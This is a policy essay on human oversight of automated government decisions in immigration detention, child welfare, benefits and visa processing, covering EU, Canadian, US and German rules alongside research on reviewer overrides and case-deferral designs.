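The first column matters for family separation because a tool with hand-picked weights can harm a family as much as one that learned its weights from data. ICE's detention tool adds up points that officials chose by hand, so it appears to fall outside the American memorandum, and a similar tool in Europe would probably fall outside the AI Act.

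Article 14 of the AI Act mostly covers how developers must build high-risk systems, which include those used to decide who gets essential public benefits and to assess many immigration and asylum cases. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, reverse its output and halt it. A separate article requires agencies to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

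None of these duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses like these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. In a proposal that the Bundestag has reproduced, the European Commission had argued that national authorities and technical standards weren't ready.

Once Article 14 applies, it will protect a person's ability to intervene, not just their presence, but it won't specify what they should intervene for. Public bodies will also have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, and a careful assessment might identify detained parents' children as people the system could harm. An agency could then design its oversight with those children in mind, but Article 14 doesn't require it to ask about them in each case.

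Canada's directive has applied since 2019 and was last substantially revised in June 2025. Federal departments fill in a questionnaire about each system, and the score puts the system at one of four levels. Software may decide alone at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two.

Departments can lower a system's score by adopting enough safeguards, such as consultation and testing. Suppose a system scores 56 percent, where anything above 50 is at least level three. With enough safeguards, the department can deduct 15 percent of the score:

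56 × 0.85 = 47.6

The system is now at level two and no longer needs a person to make the final decision. Testing may well have made it safer on average, but hasn't made it any better at identifying a deaf child.

The directive also assigns the level to a whole system rather than to each case. Software that renews fishing licences may have little effect on most people but ruin a family that fishes for a living. The rule about the final decision guarantees only that a person will make it, though the directive separately requires explanations and a way to challenge decisions, which may help that family afterwards.

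### The American memorandum

The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a Trump administration memorandum known as M-25-21, tells federal agencies how to manage their own AI. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum that Abiri had cited as an example of regulators requiring human consideration and remedies for people harmed by a decision.

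A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This applies even when a person is in charge, so the memorandum goes further than Article 22 in this respect. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including risk assessments of foreign nationals for immigration, asylum or detention. An official can rebut the presumption in writing.

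For high-impact uses, agencies have to test the system, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". The assessment must cover privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The list does not mention families or dependants, so an agency could comply in full without finding out how its detention decisions affect children.

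Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. Small, temporary pilots are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risks or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to the budget office and publish a summary.

### How Homeland Security applied it

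The Department of Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory months after the deadline, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. The inventory listed more than 50 high-impact uses. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, asked what had happened between April and July with the systems whose safeguards the department hadn't previously described.

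Some inventory entries had become less informative. Customs and Border Protection stopped classifying a mobile identity tool for travellers as high-impact, gave no reason and deleted what it had written about managing the risks. ICE reclassified its licence plate tracking tool as a pilot, although the department said the tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE also removed the safeguard fields, which had all read "in-progress". Pilots are exempt only if they are limited in scale and duration, and the inventory included no explanation of how this one qualified.

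Other changes were improvements. The department gave its reasons for downgrading a visa database and reclassified an airport screening tool as high-impact. ICE also gave a fuller account of a translation tool for immigration interviews, including its risks. The tool had been in use since June 2025, though the earlier inventory listed it as not yet deployed. If the software mistranslates a father's answer about his daughter, even a careful officer can't take her into account.

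ICE has also retired the Hurricane Score, which it had used since February 2019 to rate people in its monitoring programmes from one to five. The inventory doesn't show whether the new safeguards contributed to this, and retiring the score doesn't mean that officers now ask parents why they missed a check-in.

The Department of Homeland Security introduced a new AI directive in September 2026. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* reports that the department's chief AI officer may waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans on certain uses. One ban covers improper large-scale monitoring and predictions of people's emotional state or future behaviour. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said, "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He noted that a waiver needs no review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice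 to Congress or the public, and no end date.

Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so on paper the department still has to follow M-25-21's conditions when it waives one of that memorandum's safeguards, including the yearly recertification and the public summary. Waivers of the department's own bans are less constrained, because those bans go beyond the memorandum and so aren't covered by its conditions. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, told FedScoop that a capable AI officer could always put together a justification.

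*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that the department and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. A detainee can do little about this directly because the memorandum states that it creates no rights for the public. If ICE used a high-impact system on the father without the required human oversight, he would need some other law to challenge it.

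## Whether human reviewers bring the missing factors back

Laws that keep a person in the decision are based on the assumption that this person will notice what the system left out. That could be a fact needed for the forecast, or a consequence of the decision, such as harm to a family. A reviewer might be good at supplying missing facts but never consider the harm, and researchers have mostly studied missing facts.

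### A software fault that tested the staff

After Allegheny County introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016, a software fault showed hotline staff the wrong score for some families because database queries returned zeros for facts that were on file. The county disclosed the fault, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used it to study whether staff had acted on the wrong scores, which no one could ethically have tested by experiment. The study compared the score shown with the one the model should have produced in 11,802 referrals where staff had a real choice.

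Staff often acted as if they had seen the correct score. When the displayed score was from 11 to 15, they sent an investigator to almost 60 percent of the families whose score should have been higher, and to around 30 percent of the rest. The agency then opened a case for more than half of the families investigators visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

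Staff seem to have been better at spotting danger when the score was too low than at sparing families when it was too high. They investigated 66 percent of all families labelled "mandatory", meaning that the score made an investigation the default, and 57 percent of those given the label by mistake. Below the top scores, they treated families with inflated scores much like families whose scores were correct. Some of the wrongly labelled families may have needed an investigation anyway because of what the caller described.

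De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could open the original records, which still held the correct history, and had learned to read those records before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline staff, reports that less experienced workers follow the score more closely than senior colleagues who had worked without it. Because child welfare agencies have high staff turnover, an agency could lose most of its staff with that earlier experience within a few years, without changing any rule.

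### What staff knew and the model didn't

Hotline staff also use facts that no version of the model contains. In one Allegheny case, the score seemed high mainly because the records included the child's father. The call screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff overrode the score. Staff also discount some repeated calls that the model still counts, such as those from separated parents who keep reporting each other. A worker quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) searched criminal records only for signs of drug abuse, and said a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

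*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), by the same research team, estimates how this judgement affects racial gaps. It recalculates all the team's figures using better data from the county. If the county had decided by score alone between 2016 and 2018, investigating every high-scoring family, it would have investigated 67.9 percent of the Black children and 50.0 percent of the white children in referrals where staff had a choice. Staff who had the score investigated 50.2 and 43.1 percent, so the gap was 7.1 points instead of 17.9. Deciding by score alone would have meant investigating more children overall, which can widen a gap by itself, but the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate was also lower with staff deciding, at 1.16 instead of 1.36.

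Before the tool was introduced, however, the figures were 50.5 and 42.7 percent, a gap of 7.8 points. On this analysis, staff kept the score from widening the gap but hardly narrowed the existing one. Rittenhouse and colleagues used a different method and found that the gap did narrow. They add that both Black and white children apparently became better off.

The recalculation reversed another result. In the original data, following the score alone would have been more accurate than the staff's decisions (51.0 versus 46.5 percent). In the corrected data, the staff's decisions were more accurate (50.4 versus 48.4 percent). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, because it measures how well staff predict the tool's target, which isn't what staff are trying to do.

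Wildeman and his co-authors obtained transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 referrals. Only some of the teams could see the score, and they were supposed to discuss the referral before looking at it. The researchers found just two cases in which a high score changed the decision, both times from no investigation to some form of follow-up. Staff called middling scores useless. When they disagreed with a score, they said it must be wrong because it didn't include the new allegation or a recent divorce, or because it counted a parent the child no longer stayed with.

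Many of these reasons are good. A model built on past records can't account for a mother who stopped taking her medication last week. But the teams gave their reasons after making up their minds, and the researchers never saw them question a score that matched their decision. So the transcripts are better evidence that staff can name missing facts than that they weigh those facts well.

Grimon and Mills have stronger evidence because their Colorado trial randomised access to the score. Injury admissions fell by 21 percent in the trial. The tool's developers based the score on the family's past and left out the current allegation, so the teams always had important information that the model did not use. The researchers also searched the teams' notes for certain words. When the score was available, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3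 points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new" or "prior" (p = 0.039). Having the score seems to have led teams to ask who lived with the child and what had changed.

### Should staff follow the score more often?

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares morning meetings in another large county in the western United States, where teams could see the score, with afternoon meetings, where a technical limitation kept them from seeing it. In the analysis with the most controls, access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk referrals by about nine percentage points but didn't increase investigations of high-risk ones. The effect faded after the early months, even though staff were looking up the score more often. Because the tool predicted outcomes better than the average screener, the researchers suggest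 that agencies could make investigation the default for high-risk families unless the team gives reasons against it.

The Colorado trial gives some reason to doubt that requiring teams to investigate children with the top score would help. Among top-scoring children whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams didn't have the tool, but only about 0.1 above average when they did. A mandatory rule might have helped staff who couldn't see the score, but those who could were already finding many of the children in danger. Grimon and Mills also simulated investigating the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this approach prevented no more harm than staff who had the score, and it would have investigated Hispanic and low-income children disproportionately.

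The western county's evidence is weaker because nobody randomised the meetings, and unreliable timestamps ruled out some comparisons. Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in the Colorado trial, so the two studies aren't simply one by supporters of such tools and one by critics.

In all this research, family circumstances come up mostly as evidence about danger. Custody, for example, matters because it determines which adults the child lives with. The context that Wildeman and his co-authors list includes the caller's credibility and the services a family already receives, but not the fear that an investigator's visit might cause. Workers may think about this fear without mentioning it in meetings. But the present evidence suggests that child welfare staff are much better at supplying facts the forecast lacks than at accounting for harms or benefits that were left out.

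### Officers who mostly corrected in one direction

Immigration officers have used overrides very differently. On 5 June 2017, ICE's tool lost its option to recommend release. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions made just before and just after that date. The mix of people ICE arrested is unlikely to have changed overnight, so the software probably caused any sudden shift in decisions.

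Officers overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, which was not enough to make up for the missing option. When they did choose release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent.

Before the change, officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time and almost never overrode recommendations to detain. Hausman knows of no other setting where officials so rarely reject a recommendation to detain. In one study of criminal courts that he cites, judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain and 12 percent of those to release. He suggests that ICE officers may behave differently because they answer to supervisors, whereas judges are independent.

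His data can't separate the effect of losing the release option from the effect of new flight-risk scores, which ICE introduced at the same time. They also lack demographic details, so the study doesn't compare groups of detainees. But the pattern is hard to reconcile with officers routinely noticing families that the tool had left out, because such officers would sometimes override a recommendation to detain.

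Judges' independence doesn't guarantee good overrides either. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 percent of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they used relevant information it lacked and reacted less to striking events. Because the study measured overrides only by how defendants later behaved, some of the 90 percent may look worse than they were if they were also weighing other goals, a problem called omitted-payoff bias. That wouldn't justify jailing people the algorithm correctly rated as safe.

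*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews the wider research and concludes that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. It also argues that the policies cause harm, because an agency may feel safe adopting a poor system if a person will check it, and the policymakers and vendors responsible for the system then face less blame when it goes wrong. The hotline studies are an exception to the first conclusion, but they don't refute the second, since an agency could cite Allegheny's experienced staff to justify a system whose reviewers don't have the same records or training.

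### Four reasons a review can fail

A human reviewer might approve the father's detention without considering the deaf daughter who relies on his signing, possibly for lack of time. In Douglas County, teams spent an average of 12 minutes on a referral, including less than three on their initial deliberation. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) spent two years observing an agency where the tools themselves took up caseworkers' time. With limited time and resources, caseworkers had to collect the data for the algorithms and then repair the disruption that the algorithms caused.

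A well-designed score can also free up attention. In the Colorado trial, nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss or had uncertainty recorded in the notes. The score didn't shorten the meetings, so teams seem to have used the same time differently.

The reviewer may also lack information. If nobody recorded that the daughter is deaf, more time with the file won't reveal it. Software can make this worse by hiding the gap. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading AI platforms on invented claims for unemployment benefit, using official guidance from Colorado. Some claims deliberately left out a fact that the law required. In one, an employer had dismissed someone for using drugs at work, and the description omitted one of five things the agency had to establish. The platforms should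 have asked for more information, but with standard methods they did so for only 15 percent of the incomplete claims on average. Usually they gave a confident yes or no. An official who receives such an answer has little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

A third reviewer might know about the daughter but lack the authority to act. Australia's aged care assessors were in this position after their department banned most overrides. Formal authority can also fail in practice. An ICE officer can choose release, but if supervisors keep reversing such choices, the officer will probably stop making them.

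Finally, the reviewer may have the time, the facts and the power, but not want to use them. *The Human Factor*, a study of ICE officers and supervisors, points to the agency's enforcement priorities and the agents' own political preferences as influences on how they use the tool. Their incentives may matter too. If the father disappears after his release, somebody will ask who signed the form, but hardly anyone at the agency will hear about it if his daughter spends two months with nobody at home who can talk to her.

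Officials may also be willing to help some people and not others. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe an experiment with 904 people in the Netherlands. Participants followed advice more readily when it fit a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and didn't find the pattern. They suspect that the childcare benefits scandal, then recent, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials' willingness can change, though the effect may fade as people forget the scandal.

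The right remedy depends on which of these causes is at work. Giving officers more time won't help the father if they already want to detain him, and a sympathetic officer can't help him if the software accepts only one answer.

### What an override rate hides

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, 2 percent were in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third. People in the third profile got the least help, and AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers were among those more likely to be placed there. Clerks could change a profile, but they did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to figures from the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

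At least some of the clerks' agreement with the profiling results was probably resignation rather than trust. In the government's own evaluation, 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted it changed. HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

Clerks also had influence that the override rate didn't capture. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, a study of Polish job centres, finds that using the questionnaire took a great deal of judgement. One question asked for the main obstacle to returning to work and offered 22 set answers. If a mother said that she couldn't find childcare and that her skills were out of date, the clerk had to pick one answer, and the choice might affect her profile. The system wouldn't record an override if the clerk picked the answer with that profile in mind.

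The same override rate can therefore describe very different offices. Imagine four offices that each receive 1,000 recommendations to detain, including 50 cases where a fact about the family should change the result:

| What officials do | Override rate | Families who get the right result, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the files and override where a family needs it | 5% | 50 |
| Override 50 cases at random | 5% | 2 or 3 |
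| Adjust the answers on the form before the tool runs | 0% | 50 |
| Sign everything | 0% | 0 |

The direction of overrides also matters. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 people and detention for 900. If officials override 60 of the release recommendations and none of the detention recommendations, their override rate is 6 percent, but every override puts someone in detention. An agency can also lower the override rate without improving anyone's judgement, as ICE did when it changed its scores to match what supervisors already decided.

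A better measure of the quality of review is whether officials override the system more often when it is wrong. In Allegheny, staff declined to investigate 43 percent of the families who had the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 34 percent of all families who had it. The researchers could calculate this modest difference only because they could work out the correct scores afterwards.

When an automated system leaves out harm to families, there is no correct score against which to check the human reviewers' decisions. An agency could instead ask people who hadn't seen the system's recommendations to read a random sample of complete files and mark the cases where harm to a family should have changed the result. It could then check how many of those cases the original reviewers had caught. The readers would sometimes disagree, and they too would miss a deaf daughter if nobody had recorded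 her in the file, so someone would also have to interview a sample of the families.

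## Ways to send the right cases to a person

No agency can interview the family of everyone it makes a decision about, so it has to choose which cases get a person's full attention. Deferral means that a system hands a case to a human reviewer instead of deciding it, and reviewers can help only the families whose cases reach them.

### Facts that stop the program

A flag is a rule that stops automatic processing when the record contains a certain fact, such as sole care of a child. It is easy to build, and an auditor can check whether the program applied it. If the flag runs before the risk score is calculated, the score has no effect on whether a person sees the case.

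Which cases reach a reviewer depends a lot on the wording of the question. If a man's deaf daughter relies on his signing but his wife does most of the childcare, he would answer no to "Do you have sole care of a child?" and yes to "Does anyone depend on you for something nobody else at home can do?" A man who is the only driver in his household would also answer yes to the second question, so reviewers would get more cases that turn out to be minor.

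Flags also fail when nobody asks the question, or when the answer changes later. An agency can give the field three values ("yes", "no" and "not asked") and have the program stop for either "yes" or "not asked". It can also check the flag again whenever somebody updates the file, because circumstances may have changed. For example, a grandmother who was looking after the children may have gone into hospital. But a flag guarantees only that a person gets the case, and ICE's supervisors could detain a flagged caretaker without explaining why.

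### Circumstances that people describe themselves

Designers can write flags only for facts they have thought of. German tax law addresses this with a free-text field where taxpayers can give a reason for an official to step in. The Fiscal Code, as printed in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), requires this field on any tax return that a computer might assess alone.

In its simplest form, this trigger only checks whether the field has text in it. The software doesn't have to understand the text, so people can raise circumstances that its programmers didn't anticipate.

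The design depends on people using the free-text field sparingly. In *Freitextfeld in Steuererklärungen*, its guidance on the 2017 forms, Germany's federal chamber of tax advisers (Bundessteuerberaterkammer) said taxpayers might use the field to ask for a closer look at a legal question or to disclose that they disagree with the tax office's view. The chamber advised against using it on every return, since that would defeat the purpose of automation and provoke a reaction. It suggested using the field whenever an adviser would once have attached a covering letter.

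A detained father may have no one to help him with a form and may not read the language it is written in. An officer could instead ask him aloud whether there is anything about his family that the agency should know, and type in his answer. If this produced more entries than staff could read, a language model could, as a compromise, put them in order without removing any. This would be safer than having the model discard irrelevant entries, which would again leave a program to judge what is relevant.

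### Software that can approve but not refuse

Canada lets software approve all or part of some immigration applications, but not refuse them. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC, 2022) announced that it was extending its system to all visitor visa applications from abroad. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* confirms that software still may not refuse applications and reports that this kind of automation has assessed more than 7 million of them.

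IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes the steps for visitor records, which let people extend a stay in Canada. A tool identifies routine applications, those an officer would very probably approve, and approves their eligibility. An officer then does the security and criminal checks, makes the final decision and can overturn the tool's approval. All other applications go to an officer for a full review, and officers approve most of those too.

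IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists nine systems that make approvals, including two for people who want to live in Canada with a spouse or partner. Two others, one for electronic travel authorisations and one for emergency travel for Ukrainians, can give final approval to some applications without an officer.

A similar rule for detention would let a program release low-risk people but require an officer to make every decision to detain. ICE's tool, by contrast, can still recommend detention but has not been able to recommend release since 2017.

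One-way automation works best when a mistaken approval does little harm to anyone else. In child protection, closing a report without an investigation spares the parents a visit but may leave a child in danger, so neither result is safe to automate. A refusal is also hard to define in a programme like Australia's aged care, where a person who gets the third of eight funding levels may have needed the fifth.

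When aid is scarce, people can also lose out without anyone refusing them. Nowak, whose own system may queue people but not reject them, cites a programme in Togo that ranked households by mobile phone data to reach the poorest 29 percent. In its rural evaluation, it missed 53 percent of eligible households. A household that ranks too low gets no aid and may have no refusal to appeal.

Applicants the software doesn't approve still depend on officers. Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog* (2026) reports that immigration cases in Canada's Federal Court rose from about 6,400 in 2020 to more than 28,000 in 2025. Some lawyers partly blame automation, saying that officers now spend less time on each file. IRCC denies that technology is to blame and points to other factors. We can't tell from the figures who is right, because more refusals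 or more applicants could also produce more court cases.

One of the lawyers, Nalini Reddy, said IRCC refused a client a visitor visa because the woman's family ties in Canada suggested she would overstay. Her partner is Canadian, but her children, other family and friends are all in the Philippines. If Reddy's account is right, a human officer overlooked most of the woman's family, although no program had recommended refusing her.

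IRCC keeps its sorting rules secret to prevent fraud. The Prince Albert Daily Herald's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that applicants who were refused or delayed often can't find out whether a tool sorted their case. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) compares IRCC's official assessment of its visitor visa system with applicants' discussions on Reddit. It finds that applicants have unequal access to the logic behind decisions and that their exposure to the system depends partly on geopolitics.

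The tools also learn some of their rules from officers' past decisions. If officers used to distrust applicants with relatives in Canada, the software may seldom classify their applications as routine. The software would never refuse them, but they would wait longer and face a risk of refusal that other applicants avoid.

### Learning when to defer

Computer scientists have built systems that learn from past cases which ones to hand over. David Madras and colleagues called this "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed a way to train the model and its deferral rule together. In simplified form, the system defers a case when

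L_model(x) > L_reviewer(x) + c

Here x is everything the system knows about the case. L_model is the expected loss from the model's decision, L_reviewer is the expected loss from a reviewer's decision, and c is the cost of the review.

Suppose the model is wrong in 30 percent of cases like this one, a reviewer is wrong in 20 percent, and each review counts as 0.05 of an error. The system sends the case to the reviewer, because 0.30 is more than 0.20 + 0.05. If reviewers were wrong in 28 percent of such cases, the model would decide the case, because 0.30 is less than 0.28 + 0.05. Comparing error rates this way is better than sending a case to a person whenever the model is unsure, since a case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for a person.

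To estimate the reviewer's loss, designers need records of what reviewers decided in similar cases and how those cases turned out. The estimates go out of date when experienced staff leave. Even perfect estimates would miss any factor that the measure of loss leaves out.

The earlier detention example shows why. Releasing the father with a 0.30 risk of missing his hearing has an expected loss of 30, while detaining him costs the agency 20 and harms his family by 25. The model recommends detention, while a reviewer who knew about the family would release him. Let a review cost 5:

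| What the measure counts | Loss under the model's decision | Loss under the reviewer's decision, plus the review | Does the system defer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed hearings and the agency's costs | 20 | 35 | No |
| Harm to the family as well | 45 | 35 | Yes |

By the first measure, the reviewer's decision to release him counts as a mistake. A system trained on many such decisions would learn that reviewers tend to make mistakes in parents' cases, so it would send them fewer of those cases. The more consistently reviewers acted on harm to families, the fewer of these families they would see. Recording the daughter's deafness wouldn't help, because the system would use it only to better estimate the losses it already counted.

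Designers can add a concern to the measure if they can express it as a number. Madras and colleagues did this for differences in error rates between groups. To do the same for the daughter, the agency would first have to decide how much weight to give the harm to her. It could instead let flags overrule the learned rule, which would then sort only the unflagged cases.

### Noticing that a fact is missing

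A program can also defer to a person when the file lacks a fact that the law requires. Decisions based on incomplete information can do a lot of damage. For example, in 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of fraud.

Afane and colleagues found that AI platforms usually decided incomplete unemployment claims, and they also tested ways to prevent this. They wrote 250 questions about Colorado's unemployment insurance law and left critical facts out of 56 percent of them. The correct response to those incomplete questions was to ask for more information. All the systems could consult the statutes and the state's guidance for its staff.

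The researchers first used a standard prompt. They then gave three of the systems stricter instructions, which told them to check every legal requirement and withhold a decision if critical information was missing. These are the shares of correct responses:

| System | Complete facts, standard prompt | Missing facts, standard prompt | Complete facts, stricter instructions | Missing facts, stricter instructions |
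|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | Not reported | Not reported |

With the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 68 percent of the incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. The stricter instructions made GPT 5.2 much better at recognising when information was missing, but worse at deciding cases that had enough information.

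The researchers' own method, SPEC, makes the model work in stages. The model first lists everything the law and guidance require, then checks each item against the facts. A separate step reviews that check and judges whether any gap could change the result. If one could, the system names the missing facts instead of deciding the case. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, SPEC gave the correct response in 89 percent of complete cases and 89 percent of incomplete ones. When the researchers merged the review step with the check, SPEC's score on incomplete cases fell to 70 percent.

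Afane and colleagues cite a study in which real adjudicators sought more facts in 87 percent of claims, and argue that SPEC's advantage would therefore probably be even greater in practice. That is true in comparison with the standard prompt, but not with the stricter instructions for GPT 5.2. If 87 percent of claims were incomplete, GPT 5.2's overall accuracy would be

0.87 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.68 = 0.87

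This is only two points behind SPEC, compared with nine points on the test questions. An agency might get most of the benefit from a longer prompt.

The test was also simpler than real work, because the researchers removed facts cleanly, whereas real files contain vague statements and conflicting accounts. The models tested are now about a year old, and newer ones may hold back more reliably when they should.

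SPEC detects missing information only if that information is included in the requirements it is given. If the detention guidance doesn't require information about who depends on the detainee, a file that omits the deaf daughter counts as complete. An agency could change the guidance to require a record of who depends on the detainee, for what, and who could take over. The program would then have to request this information before continuing.

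### How many cases reviewers can take

Any of these triggers can send reviewers more cases than they can handle. Suppose an agency has 10,000 cases, of which 400 involve serious harm to a family. A flag catches 80 percent of the 400 and wrongly stops 10 percent of the other 9,600:

400 × 0.80 + 9,600 × 0.10 = 320 + 960 = 1,280

Reviewers get 1,280 cases, and the flag misses 80 families. At 30 minutes a case, the reviews take 640 hours. The agency could make the flag narrower or wider:

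| Flag | Share of harmed families caught | Share of other cases stopped | Cases to review | Hours | Families missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 60% | 2% | 432 | 216 | 160 |
| Original | 80% | 10% | 1,280 | 640 | 80 |
| Wide | 95% | 30% | 3,260 | 1,630 | 20 |

The original flag catches 80 more families than the narrow one and takes 424 more hours, or about five hours per additional family. The wide flag catches another 60, at more than 16 hours each. Five hours of work seems well worth it to keep a child with her father. Sixteen may be too, but an agency with a fixed number of staff would have to take those hours from other work.

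If the agency chooses the original flag but has only 320 hours, reviewers can either spend 15 minutes on each case or leave half waiting. Three in four of the cases they see will involve no serious family harm, so they may get used to clearing cases quickly and overlook the ones that do.

Combining the flag with one-way automation would shorten the queue. Suppose the program would release 60 percent of the flagged people anyway. If those releases go ahead without a review, 512 cases remain, which would take 256 hours to review. The agency would need an exception for people accused of domestic violence, whose release could endanger the family that the flag is supposed to protect.

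The agency also has to decide what happens to people while they wait for a review. A father who spends three weeks in jail before anyone reads about his daughter has already lost much of what the review was meant to protect. In detention cases, a person would have to do the review within the 48 hours officers have to make their first decision, or the agency would have to release the father until the review was done.

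### What reviewers need when a case arrives

The reviewer's screen should show the fact that triggered the review before it shows the score. In the father's case, it could open with his own account and the school's letter about his daughter's sign language. The reviewer would write down a first view before seeing the score, as the teams in Douglas County were supposed to do. Hiding the score altogether would probably be a mistake, given the evidence from Colorado that access to a score can help staff focus.

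Both the rules and the software also need to let the reviewer choose a different result from the system's. If disagreeing with the system takes a written explanation and a second signature, while agreeing takes one click, a busy reviewer has a reason to agree. The agency can instead require reasons for both choices in flagged cases.

Recorded reasons help only if they address the facts of the case. According to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025), the department now includes the officer's decision notes with refusal letters. That is an improvement, but Jacqueline Bonisteel, an immigration lawyer in Ottawa, told The Canadian Press that almost every refusal contains the same "canned lines". A useful note on the father would state that his daughter relies on his signing and explain why that did or didn't change the result.

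Finally, auditors have to check unflagged cases too, or they will never find the 80 families that the flag missed. German tax law guards against such misses by requiring tax offices that use automated risk systems to pick enough cases at random for a full examination by officials. Officials must also be able to select cases themselves, and the authorities must regularly check whether the system is achieving its aims.

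The random sample has to be fairly large. In the capacity example, 80 of the 8,720 unflagged cases are missed families, which is fewer than one in a hundred. An auditor who reads 200 of these cases has about a 16 percent chance of finding no missed families, and might wrongly conclude that the flag works perfectly. With 500 cases, that chance falls to about 1 percent, but the audit takes 250 hours at 30 minutes a case.
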